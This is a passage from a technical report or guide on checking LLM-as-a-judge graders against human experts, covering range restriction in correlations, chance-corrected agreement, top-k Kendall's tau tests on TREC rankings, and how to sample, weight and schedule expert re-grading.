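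Correlations fall for a different reason, which is that strong models often lie close together in quality. Suppose the judge's scores for whole models differ from the experts' by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation *s*, the correlation is

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + 5²).

When *s* = 20, as with models of widely varying quality, *r* is 0.97. When *s* = 5, as with models of similar quality, *r* is 0.71, even though the judge's errors are just as large. Kendall's tau falls in the same way when a ranking includes only the best systems.

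*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compared an automatic grader of olympiad proofs with human experts, may contain an example. On the advanced problems, the correlation between their average grades was 0.93 over 14 public models but 0.87 over 170 internal models, which the developers had built on the way to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the grader's errors were equally large in both groups, the drop could be explained by the internal models' average grades having a spread about 30% narrower. Grades probably do vary less among versions of one system than among 14 assorted public models. But the grader may also have been worse at grading the internal models, and we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

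The mean absolute difference between judge and expert scores still works when the scores fall within a narrow range. In the example above, it is about 4 points in both fields. A narrow range distorts the intraclass correlation, which depends on how much the outputs differ from one another and also falls when a judge is too harsh or too lenient overall. Li and colleagues report both measures, dividing the mean absolute difference by the length of the scale.

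The hardest false alarm to rule out comes from ambiguous outputs. As models improve, experts may see more outputs that they could reasonably pass or fail, and so agree less with each other. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges at their default settings were right on 96.8% of the items on which people nearly agreed and on 64.2% of the ambiguous ones. If the share of ambiguous items rose from 10% to 40%, the same judges' accuracy would fall from about 94% to 84%. Both *p* and *q* can fall in this case too, so the evaluator should compare judge-expert agreement with agreement among the experts on the same outputs. If both have dropped by about the same amount, the judge is probably not the cause.

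This comparison is fair only if each figure measures agreement between two individual raters. Many studies compare the judge with the majority vote of several experts, which is less noisy than any single expert's verdict. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right 80% of the time on pass/fail questions, and their errors are independent. Any two of them then agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the experts' majority 74% of the time. The judge therefore looks better than the experts even though it is equally accurate. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found higher agreement between its judge and the majority than between pairs of annotators, and for this reason warns against comparing the two figures directly.

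The comparison with human-human agreement is also less informative when experts barely agree. If their verdicts are close to guesses, the judge's agreement with them can't be much lower than their agreement with each other, however bad the judge is. A shrinking gap for the strongest models is reassuring only if the experts still agree on those models clearly more often than chance.

### GDPval's automated grader

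OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows how several of these effects can occur at once. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. For 220 of these tasks, experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the researchers also trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

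Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves. Each verdict counts as 1 if the rater prefers the model's work, 0 if the rater prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on an output is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, averaged over pairs of raters, so a tie and a win count as half in agreement. The two figures are comparable because both are based on pairs of individual raters, but neither corrects for chance. Two raters who picked a win, a tie or a loss at random, with equal probability, would score about 56%.

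In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues report that "both agreement metrics are highest for less capable models". The two metrics are the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other. They explain that weaker models' work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. The per-model values appear only in a chart.

Chance agreement explains part of this pattern. If experts prefer a weak model's work only 10% of the time, two raters who choose at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time. For a model that wins half of its comparisons, they will agree 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa less suitable for verdicts on a three-step scale, but a weighted kappa would have corrected for chance agreement while giving partial credit for near misses. Without that correction, the fall in agreement for stronger models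 doesn't show that the grader got worse at judging them.

The grader agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and its agreement came closest to human-human agreement on work by other companies' models. Those included Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in the expert comparisons, so capability alone can't explain the shortfall. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that the grader favours work like its own, as other researchers have found for language models in general. After allowing for proof quality and the strictness of each judge, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such effect in their proofs, at most 0.033 on their scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps taste matters less in judging proofs than in judging slide decks.

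The experts may have had their own preferences too, because the blinding was imperfect. Model names were removed from the files, but the style and content were left alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The researchers still recommend expert comparison as the main method and don't regard the grader as a full substitute.

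### Validating a judge again before adding newer models

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, by Zhang and Coston, is one of the few studies to validate the same judge again before using it on newer models. Zhang and Coston asked models to write code for predicting risks, such as which children are likely to come back to the attention of child protection services. Past decisions distort such predictions because children who received help look less at risk than they would have been without it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave each response five labels, including whether the code corrected for this distortion and whether the text described the code accurately.

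The researchers tested six models in August 2026 and added five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, keeping the judge and rubric fixed. Before any judge output was available, they chose a core sample of 105 new responses, 21 per model, covering every combination of prompt and subject area. They collected a separate sample of 45 hard cases, nine per model, with unusual methods or difficult scoring decisions. One author graded the samples by hand. When Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 during the study, the researchers checked 21 more responses from the new model.

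The table compares the judge's agreement with the author on the older and newer models. It gives a range of kappas for the older models because the study reports them in four groups.

| Label | Older models | Newer models, core sample | Newer models, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code corrects for past decisions | 100%, kappa 1.00 | 99%, kappa 0.95 | 100%, kappa 1.00 |
| Text mentions the problem | 93%, kappa 0.81–0.89 | 90%, kappa 0.53 | 87%, kappa 0.61 |
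| Text describes the code accurately | 98%, kappa 0.84–1.00 | 97%, kappa 0.00 | 96%, kappa 0.65 |
| What the response claims to estimate | 96%, kappa 0.82–1.00 | 88%, kappa 0.76 | 89%, kappa 0.79 |
| Text states its assumptions | 95%, kappa 0.86–1.00 | 93%, kappa 0.87 | 89%, kappa 0.83 |

Raw agreement on mentioning the problem hardly changed. Kappa dropped mostly because the newer models mention the problem far more often, which made the labels lopsided and raised the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 52% for the older Claude models' responses on child welfare and about 80% for the core sample of newer models.

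The kappa of zero for accurate descriptions is more worrying. The judge missed all three inaccuracies in the core sample, so its measured *q* was 0, although three cases are far too few to estimate *q* well (the 95% interval runs from 0 to 56%). The judge must have caught most of the older models' inaccuracies, or its kappas for those models could not have been so high. The hard cases suggest that it had not entirely lost this ability. Based on the published figures for those cases, the judge either caught two of four inaccuracies, or caught the only two and wrongly flagged two accurate descriptions.

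The separate sample of hard cases was useful because the core sample contained so few errors. Simply combining the two samples' results would produce a figure that does not describe ordinary responses, because the researchers deliberately picked difficult cases for the separate sample.

There may be a real decline in agreement on the label for what a response claims to estimate. Raw agreement fell from 96% to 88%, more than sampling noise would readily explain, and was only 76% on the extra responses from Sonnet 5.5. Without a second human grader, we can't tell whether the judge got worse or the newer models' claims were harder for anyone to classify.

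The researchers decided to keep the judge after considering raw agreement, kappa, label frequencies and the types of disagreement together. That decision seems right for their main result, because the judge's labels for the code itself stayed reliable in every sample. The inaccuracies the judge missed matter more for a secondary result, which is that misleading claims fell from 8.1% of the older models' responses to 0.15% of the newer models' under comparable prompts. But in 129 of the 131 misleading responses from older models, the fault was in the code, which the judge still labeled reliably.

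### Sampling by low, medium and high performance

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in agreement for stronger models. The study tested models on 115 questions from German university tax law exams. The judge, GPT-4o, received the full reference solution and decided how many points an answer earned for each legal statement in it.

To validate the judge, the researchers took answers from four models. They ranked each model's answers by the judge's percentage score and split them into equal thirds of low, medium and high performance. They drew questions at random from each third and, within these, favoured statements to which the judge had given between 5% and 95% of the points. Three evaluators with experience in tax law or its applications graded the resulting 101 statements.

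On the 59 statements with valid scores from both the judge and the humans, Kendall's tau between the two was 0.72. For each of the four models separately, it was between 0.73 and 0.76, although their share of the examination points ranged from 9% for Llama 3.2 3B to 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

This is weaker evidence of stable agreement than it looks. There were only about 15 statements per model, and even for all 59 together the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.82. Tau also wouldn't fall if the judge were uniformly more generous to one model. The human reference was noisy too. All three evaluators graded 20 of the statements but gave the same score on only three of them, and most of the other statements had a single human grader.

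The sampling also made it hard to detect errors that the judge missed. "High" refers to the third of each model's answers that the judge scored highest, and the researchers included statements with nearly full marks only when they needed them to fill the sample. If a strong model writes a convincing but wrong answer and the judge gives it full marks, a human grader will rarely see it. Partial-credit cases are useful for studying how graders handle ambiguity, but to estimate *q* for strong models, an evaluator needs a random sample of the outputs that the judge gave full marks.

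## Disagreement among the top-ranked systems and outputs

A judge can rank a large set of models of varying quality almost perfectly and still put the best few in the wrong order. The top-k test shows whether this has happened, and it needs no new grading if experts have already scored every model.

### The top-k test

An evaluator can rank all the graded models by the experts' scores, keep the k best, and calculate Kendall's tau between the experts' and the judge's rankings of those models. The evaluator can then repeat the calculation with a smaller k, for example 20, 10 and 5.

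The result is easier to read as a share of swapped pairs. If there are no ties,

share of swapped pairs = (1 − tau) / 2.

A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are swapped, and a tau of 0.5 means 25%. At a tau of 0, half the pairs are swapped, which is no better than chance.

The k best models have to be chosen by the experts' scores, because choosing them by the judge's scores would leave out any excellent model that the judge underrates. But expert scores also contain some luck, and a model that reaches the top partly through lucky grades will probably rank lower with the judge, even if the judge is right.

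Tau is also noisy when k is small. Five models form only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent models changes tau by 0.2, and a random order would have a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time.

### The dispute over TREC 2024

The fullest argument about such a test concerns search systems and comes from TREC, a competition series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. In 2024, 19 teams entered 77 systems in a track where each system had to return the 100 most relevant passages for each of 301 queries. NIST assessors graded passages for 27 of the queries on a scale from 0 to 3. UMBRELA, a judge that consists of a prompt for GPT-4o, independently graded the same passages.

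Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, scored every system twice, once with the judge's grades and once with manual ones. The score was nDCG over the first 20 passages. It runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant passages come first. The two resulting rankings of systems had a tau of 0.89. The average tau on single queries was only 0.55, but the disagreements largely cancelled out over 27 queries. The researchers concluded that the judge's grades can replace manual ones for ranking systems. One of the co-authors, Soboroff, had argued against letting a language model write the answer key.

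In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) applied the top-k test to the same data. Tau was about 0.85 among the best 60 of the 75 systems they counted, 0.51 among the best 20 and 0.56 among the best 15. The judge and the assessors therefore disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs among the leading systems. The assessors ranked the judge's top system fifth, and the judge ranked the assessors' top system sixth.

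The published figures also show how weak systems raise the overall tau. The 15 weakest systems appear in 1,005 of the 2,775 possible pairs, more than a third, and the judge seems to have swapped only 10 to 20 of those.

Clarke and Dietz concede that some of the disagreement may be noise, since the assessors graded only 27 queries and the comparison has no error bars. Upadhyay and colleagues tested how the number of queries affects tau across all the systems. Tau averaged 0.81 with random sets of 18 queries and 0.77 with sets of nine. Tau among the top 20 could easily be unstable too. Clarke and Dietz reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to replace the assessors, particularly when other researchers will reuse the grades to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. That seems fair, because such comparisons are made at the top of the ranking, where the evidence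 for the judge is weakest.

### Later evidence

A year later, several of the same researchers repeated the comparison with longer queries and grades from a panel of language models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). They again found that the two rankings matched closely, and they called the automated method "a reliable run-level surrogate" for manual evaluation (a run is one system's set of results).

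They also published both scores, based on 22 queries, for all 46 systems, so anyone can apply the top-k test. Tau is 0.92 for all the systems, 0.81 for the best 20, 0.51 for the best 10 and 0.60 for the best five. The drop that Clarke and Dietz described appears again, though it starts further up the ranking.

The 2025 track also tested judges directly by having teams submit automatic grades for single passages, from 0 to 4 depending on how many parts of the query a passage covers. The best submissions matched the assessor's grade in only 30% to 34% of cases, and the highest kappa was 0.21. Some submissions reached 32% with a kappa of about zero, which is no better than chance. Exact agreement is a strict measure on a five-point scale, because a 3 in place of a 4 counts as a miss. Still, these judges are clearly much worse at grading single passages than the ranking of whole systems suggests,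 because errors on hundreds of passages average out in the ranking.

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the worry about top-ranked systems. Their method writes checklists of questions that a good research report should answer, and a language model then checks each report against the list. They compared the resulting ranking of 59 report-writing systems with one based on checklists written by people. Tau was 0.73 for all 59 systems and 0.75 for the 12 that the teams had marked as their highest priority. With a rival method for writing checklists, tau fell from 0.64 for all 59 to 0.55 for the same 12.

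This is encouraging but inconclusive. Li and colleagues say that their test differs from a strict top-k test because a team's favourite entry may not be among the best overall. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.03, more than the difference they found. A language model also applied the human-written checklists, and when people applied them instead, tau for the whole field was only 0.51.

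### When the systems use the judge's own signal

A search system can use a judge to grade the passages it retrieves, then move the highest-graded ones to the top. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system in the 2024 track did this with the same grades that the evaluator uses.

| Systems kept | Tau as submitted | Swapped pairs | Tau after reordering by the judge | Swapped pairs |
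|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 8% | 0.63 | 18% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24% | 0.44 | 28% |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.49 | 26% |
| Best 10 | – | – | 0.38 | 31% |
| Best 5 | – | – | −0.40 | 70% |

The figure for the best five is the most striking but also the least reliable. It means seven of the ten pairs were swapped, and a random order would do at least as badly 24% of the time. Tau fell by just 0.07 among the best 20 and the best 15, where both versions are available.

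The scores are stronger evidence. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 with the judge's grades, which is close to perfect, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the assessors' grades. At this level, the judge's grades inflated scores by about 0.25 and left almost no room to show further improvement.

The assessors' grades confirm that reordering by the judge improved the systems, but the judge's grades then gave no further information about them. A small example with pass/fail verdicts shows why. It uses the earlier judge, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, and two models whose drafts are good 50% and 80% of the time. Each developer submits only the drafts the judge approves.

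| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts per 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Good drafts that pass the screen | 45 | 72 |
| Bad drafts that pass the screen | 15 | 6 |
| Experts' score for submitted outputs | 75% | 92% |
| Same judge's score for submitted outputs | 100% | 100% |

Both models have improved, but experts still find a 17-point gap between them, while the judge's ratings show none. The judge has already approved every remaining bad output, so its *q* on the submitted outputs is 0, even though the judge has not changed.

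A developer will rarely have the evaluator's exact judge and prompt. The effect should then be weaker, but it doesn't disappear if the two judges share many of their mistakes, as language models seem to. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ten of the 59 systems relied on a Llama model. When Llama also wrote the evaluator's checklists, those ten received inflated scores, and tau for all 59 systems was 0.32. When Claude wrote the checklists, tau was 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shared model, but the Llama checklists were also less well tailored to the person asking, so they may just have been worse.

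Clarke and Dietz predict that agreement between judges and human assessors will decline as developers build grading by language models into their systems in more refined ways, for example through automatically generated training data. If they are right, a judge could come to agree less with the experts even if the tasks, the judge and the experts stay the same. Validating the judge on last year's models would not reveal this, because fewer of those models had learned from similar judges. Evaluators can check for it by asking developers which judges they used for training or selection, then comparing the judge's bias toward models developed with a related judge with its bias toward models of similar quality developed without one.

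### The same pattern in translation and summarization

Researchers saw agreement fall at the top of rankings well before they used language models as judges. In machine translation, most relied on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, tested such metrics on the systems entered in an annual translation competition. They calculated the correlation between metric scores and human ratings for smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank and was close to zero or negative for the top four systems.

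High translation quality alone doesn't explain the drop in correlation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether the metrics were unreliable on very good translations by checking the four language pairs in which the best systems came close to human quality. The correlation fell for German to English and English to German, stayed the same for English to Russian, and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality.

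Results for summaries of news articles are just as mixed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) had crowd workers check which facts from a reference summary appeared in the summaries of 25 recent systems. When all 25 systems were ranked together, the metrics agreed less with the workers as the comparison narrowed to fewer top systems, and some correlations turned negative. But for systems that write their own sentences, ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, stayed highly correlated with the workers' judgments however small the group. For systems that copy sentences from the article, several ROUGE metrics improved as the group shrank. The researchers ran no significance tests because there were so few systems.

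Some metrics also agree with human rankings more closely than others on the same top systems. In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) tested their own COMET metrics, trained on human ratings, on the five best systems for each language pair in the 2019 competition. The best version reached an average tau of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for BLEU, which means that about 17% and 31% of system pairs, respectively, were ranked in the opposite order from the human ranking. Tau varied widely between language pairs, with standard deviations of 0.23 for COMET and 0.37 for BLEU. Agreement therefore often drops among the top systems, but not always, and a better metric or judge can make the drop smaller.

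### Range restriction, noise and real failure

Tau falls when only closely matched systems remain, even if the judge's errors are no larger than before. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, if each system's score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the judge will rank two systems in the wrong order about 31% of the time when they are one point apart, and less than 1% of the time when they are five points apart.

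When systems vary widely in quality, a metric's overall agreement with people can therefore hide how little it helps with the comparisons researchers actually make. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that new summarization systems typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a metric that counts shared words. When they recalculated tau using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, it fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on one dataset and from 0.73 to 0.00 on another, because most of the metric's apparent agreement with people came from pairs that were easy to order.

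To find out whether disagreement is worse at the top of a ranking, an evaluator has to compare the top with an equally narrow band lower down. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, after an earlier study had concluded that metrics disagree with each other about high-scoring summaries. They divided the range of scores into three equally wide bands. On one dataset, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.24 for low-scoring summaries, 0.38 for middling ones and 0.33 for the best. The metrics disagreed in every band, and the top band was not consistently the worst. The study compares metrics with each other rather than with people, but the method works equally well for comparing a judge with experts.

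Mathur and colleagues instead kept the number of systems fixed. They calculated the correlation for the four worst systems, then moved up one place at a time until they reached the four best. For translation from German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups differed by only one system. The researchers found no consistent trend with quality and concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether the metrics are less reliable at the top.

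The TREC 2025 scores that Upadhyay and colleagues published allow the same kind of check for language-model judges. The table divides the 40 best systems into groups of ten. "Width" is the gap between the highest and lowest assessor scores in a group, and "judge error" is the standard deviation of the difference between the judge's score and the assessors'. Both are in points out of 100.

| Assessors' ranking | Width | Judge error | Tau |
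|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| 11–20 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 21–30 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 31–40 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 0.82 |

Tau is lowest in the third group, where the systems are closest together, and highest in the fourth, where they are furthest apart. The judge's errors are about as large for the ten best systems as for the others. Adding random errors of this size to the assessors' scores would swap about eight of the 45 pairs among the ten best. The judge swapped 11, which is not clearly more. So the drop in tau among the top systems in 2025 looks like range restriction, with no sign that the judge was worse at grading them. The 2024 drop may have the same cause, but testing this would require the individual systems' scores.

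The experts' ranking is also uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues estimated how much human rankings would change if people graded a different sample of 100 documents, and found a tau of at most 0.80 to 0.85 between two such rankings. Even a perfect judge would therefore not reach a tau of 1 against a single human ranking, and its tau would be well below 1 among systems of similar quality.

These results suggest three checks before an evaluator blames the judge for a low tau at the top:

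- Compare the top models with a lower group of the same number and width. If tau is similar in both, the top is not special.
- Compare the size of the judge's errors in the two groups. This still works when no lower group has the same width.
- Split the experts' grades into two random halves by task, rank the top models with each half and calculate tau between the two rankings. Then compare the judge with each half in turn, using the same tasks. If the judge matches a half about as well as the halves match each other, the experts' data are too noisy to show a fault in the judge.

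The judge is really failing at the top of the ranking if two conditions hold. First, its errors are larger there or consistently favour certain models. Second, when the experts are split into two halves, the halves agree with each other clearly better than the judge agrees with them. The reordered systems in Clarke and Dietz's simulation meet the first condition beyond doubt, since neither narrow gaps nor noise can explain scores that are 25 points too high.

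Range restriction is still a problem for anyone who needs to know which model is best. The models have become too similar for the judge to separate, which counts as a loss of tracking even though the judge is no worse than before. More tasks will help if the errors vary randomly from task to task, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend running the automatic metric on every available output even if people can grade only a few. But if the judge overrates one model's style on every task, adding tasks will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

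### Sorting individual disagreements

Tau measures how often the judge reverses the experts' order of two models, but someone has to read the outputs to find out why. A useful sample includes a random selection of the newest models' outputs that the judge ranked highest, along with the outputs on which the judge and the expert differ most. Errors that the judge missed end up among its highest-ranked outputs, and any that the first expert also missed would not show up as disagreements. The evaluator should also include some ordinary outputs on which both agree, or the adjudicators will know that every case is disputed.

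Two or more further experts then grade each output without seeing the earlier verdicts or the model's name. They should not see the judge's verdict because it would probably bring their grades closer to the judge's. In one version of the TREC 2024 grading, assessors saw only passages that the judge had called at least slightly relevant, and their rankings of systems on single queries had an average tau of 0.62 with the judge's. In another version, the assessors also saw the judge's grade for each passage, and tau was 0.72. The two versions covered different queries, so part of the difference may be chance.

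After recording their own grades, the adjudicators read both original verdicts and any reasons given, then decide what caused the disagreement. The examples for the third and fourth causes below, and the passage about goth rock, come from Upadhyay and colleagues' study of the 2024 track.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed an error | A judge passes a proof that leaves out a case | Give the judge a reference answer or replace it |
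| The judge rejected correct work | A judge gives little credit to a passage on goth rock because it misses the link to the query | Add the valid alternative to the rubric, or use a judge with more knowledge |
| The expert erred | For a query about cancer on "the east coast", an assessor gives full marks to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage | Correct the expert's grade |
| The rubric is unclear | A judge counts batteries and light bulbs as electronic devices, and an assessor does not | Rewrite the rubric and grade the affected outputs again |
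| Matter of taste | Two experts prefer different slide decks, both free of errors | Accept both verdicts and report how often experts agree |

Mistakes by the experts make the judge's *p* and *q* both look worse than they are.

Some cases fit more than one cause. One TREC query asked what change Marius made in the Roman empire, and one passage described Marius accurately through a series of clues but never named him. The judge gave the passage full marks, while the assessor gave it none. The assessor may have missed the connection, or may have thought that a passage has to name its subject to be useful, which the grading instructions didn't settle. When adjudicators disagree about such a case, the evaluator should record it as an unclear rubric instead of forcing a decision about who was right. The researchers who discussed these cases had also developed the judge, so an evaluator who wants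 a fair count should use adjudicators with no stake in the result.

Many disagreements are only differences in strictness. In the 2024 track, the judge and the assessors both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but the judge also gave it to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower. Adjudicators should therefore record whether a disagreement is only one grade or changes whether the work counts as usable. The evaluator should also check whether the judge is equally generous to all models, since only uneven generosity changes the ranking.

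Reviewing the most extreme disagreements also makes experts seem wrong more often than they are. Suppose experts err on 2% of pass/fail verdicts and the judge on 6%, independently of each other. They disagree on about 7.8% of outputs, and the expert is wrong in nearly a quarter of those cases. The random sample of outputs avoids this distortion for the part of the range it covers, because the evaluator knows how many outputs the sample represents.

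To track a judge over time, the evaluator should count the disagreements from each cause per 100 randomly chosen outputs, separately for each model generation. Each cause's share of all disagreements can mislead. If clearer instructions halve the number of disputes about the rubric, missed errors make up a larger share of the disagreements even though the judge misses no more than before.

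## Periodic re-grading by experts: sampling, cost and decision rules

An evaluator needs new expert grades for each model generation to track how a judge's errors change. In a re-grading round, experts grade a new sample of outputs that the judge has also scored, and the evaluator compares the results with those of the previous round. Rounds are expensive, so the evaluator should decide in advance when to hold one, which outputs to sample and what result would count against the judge.

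### When to re-grade and what to compare

The clearest reason for a new round of expert grading is a new generation of graded models. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, the judges agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.8 in both cases). But the judges were lenient on the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. An evaluator who had checked the judges only on weaker models would have missed this leniency.

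An evaluator should also run a new round of expert grading when the judge's model, prompt or settings change, because the old error rates were measured on a different judge. Even if nothing has visibly changed, experts should re-grade after a fixed time, since the mix of tasks can shift gradually and experts can become stricter.

How long to wait between re-gradings depends on how quickly the outputs change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly programme for a service that explains its recommendations to users. Each week human raters grade about 300 explanations, including some the judge passed, some it sent back for revision and some it dropped. The sample favours newer catalogue items, where the team expects problems to appear first. The judge has to stay within a band whose width depends on how much the raters disagree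 with each other, so a harder sample doesn't count against it. It stayed within the band every week of a large online trial, and the team never had to re-tune it. One weakness is that careless raters also widen the band.

Benchmarks of leading models change more slowly, and one round per model generation is probably enough, with a yearly round if no new generation arrives. In every round the evaluator should record *p*, *q*, judge bias and human-human agreement, with capability levels as sampling strata. If the tasks have changed since the last round, experts should also grade an older model's outputs on the new tasks. Otherwise a harder set of tasks will look like a worse judge. (A fixed anchor set, such as Li proposes, can show separately whether the judge itself has changed.)

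### Why random sampling has to continue

Evaluators have good reasons to choose some outputs deliberately, especially those with top scores, where missed errors are concentrated. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, gives another reason. Its judge labeled about 79% of facts as supported, so an annotator who called every fact supported would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time. Sampling equal numbers of facts with each label reduced that annotator's agreement to about 50%. The paper points out that agreement on such a sample no longer estimates agreement in actual use.

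A targeted sample can make a judge look worse than it is. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) checked an automatic evaluator of written justifications on 120 cases, 78 of which the evaluator had marked as failures. A human agreed with the evaluator on 91.7% of the sample, including all of its passes. Because the evaluator rarely marked failures in normal use, agreement rose to 98.6% when the sample was weighted to match the normal mix of passes and failures. The human could see the evaluator's verdicts, which probably raised both figures.

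Using a judge's labels to choose which items experts re-grade can also make the judge look better. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people labeled 200 survey responses, half drawn at random and half selected using the language model's labels. Agreement was lower on the random half, where the model's kappas with the two raters were 0.71 and 0.66. Each rater found only 9 to 13 positive cases there, so the difference could be due to chance.

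An evaluator who knows the sampling rates can correct the distortion. Suppose a judge approves 900 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 100. Experts grade 200 of the approved outputs and find 10 bad ones, and they grade 50 of the rejected outputs and find 10 good ones.

| | As counted in the sample | Weighted to all 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that the judge approved | 10 | 45 |
| Bad outputs that the judge rejected | 40 | 80 |
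| *q* | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Raw agreement | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Each approved output in the sample represents 4.5 outputs, and each rejected one represents 2. Without these weights, the evaluator would badly overestimate the judge's ability to catch errors, even though raw agreement would hardly change.

Weighting works only if every output had some chance of selection. If experts look only at cases flagged as suspicious, nobody learns how many errors are in the rest. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) avoided this mistake. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. Without seeing the verdicts, one author labeled all 252, plus 252 cases on which the judges agreed. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%.

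If the verdicts were pass or fail, these figures imply that DeepSeek alone differed from the human on about 3.5% of responses, and that both judges differed from the human on about 5%. The second judge therefore agreed with DeepSeek on nearly 60% of DeepSeek's apparent errors, and looking for errors only where the judges disagreed, though inexpensive, would have missed these.

About two thirds of the expert grades could reasonably go to a random sample of outputs from each model generation, and the other third to targeted cases, chiefly outputs with top scores and outputs on which two judges disagree. The main error rates come from the random sample. The targeted cases help show how the judge fails, but they can be included in the estimates only if they are weighted to account for how they were selected.

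### How many experts grade each output

One expert's grade can be unreliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a single annotator's grade on a 0–4 scale had a reliability of 0.571, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.802. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to predict the effect of adding graders, gives about the same value for three graders. It gives 0.73 for two and 0.87 for five, so the gain from each extra grader shrinks quickly.

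With a fixed budget, grading another output is often more useful than getting a second opinion on the same one. Dorner and Hardt argued this for comparisons of yes-or-no classifiers in *Don't Label Twice* (2024). But measuring agreement between experts requires more than one of them to grade some of the same outputs. A sensible compromise is to have three experts grade a random quarter of the outputs and one expert grade each of the rest, with a third of the outputs in that quarter coming from the newest models.

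Experts with little time may grade very few of the same outputs, and the usual tests then don't work. One of these, the alternative annotator test, compares how well the judge and each human annotator in turn match the rest of the group. The judge passes if it can replace at least half of the annotators. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to grades of students' answers about judging online information, and also measured whether agreement within the group rose or fell when a model took a human's place. The study had no agreed correct grades, so it could measure only whether the grades were consistent, not whether they were right.

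*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to annotators with no shared items. In its simulations, judges that were worse than the human annotators passed less than 5% of the time, and pass rates were similar whether each annotator labeled one item or all of them. Judges that were better than the annotators passed less often when there were few annotations per item or only two possible labels, so pass/fail grading needs a larger sample. The false-pass rate also stayed below 5% when the simulated humans and judge shared a bias, though no test based on human labels can show that the humans are biased.

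These tests can also be too easy. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) gave its judges an allowance of 0.2, which the test's creators recommend when the annotators are experts, and both judges beat all three experts. The paper does not treat this as proof that the judges are adequate, because the test gets easier as the experts disagree more. The researchers had also set minimum levels of agreement among the experts, 0.80 for one type of label and 0.667 for another. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the paper draws no conclusion about either judge. That was the right decision, and it was possible only because the minimums had been set beforehand.

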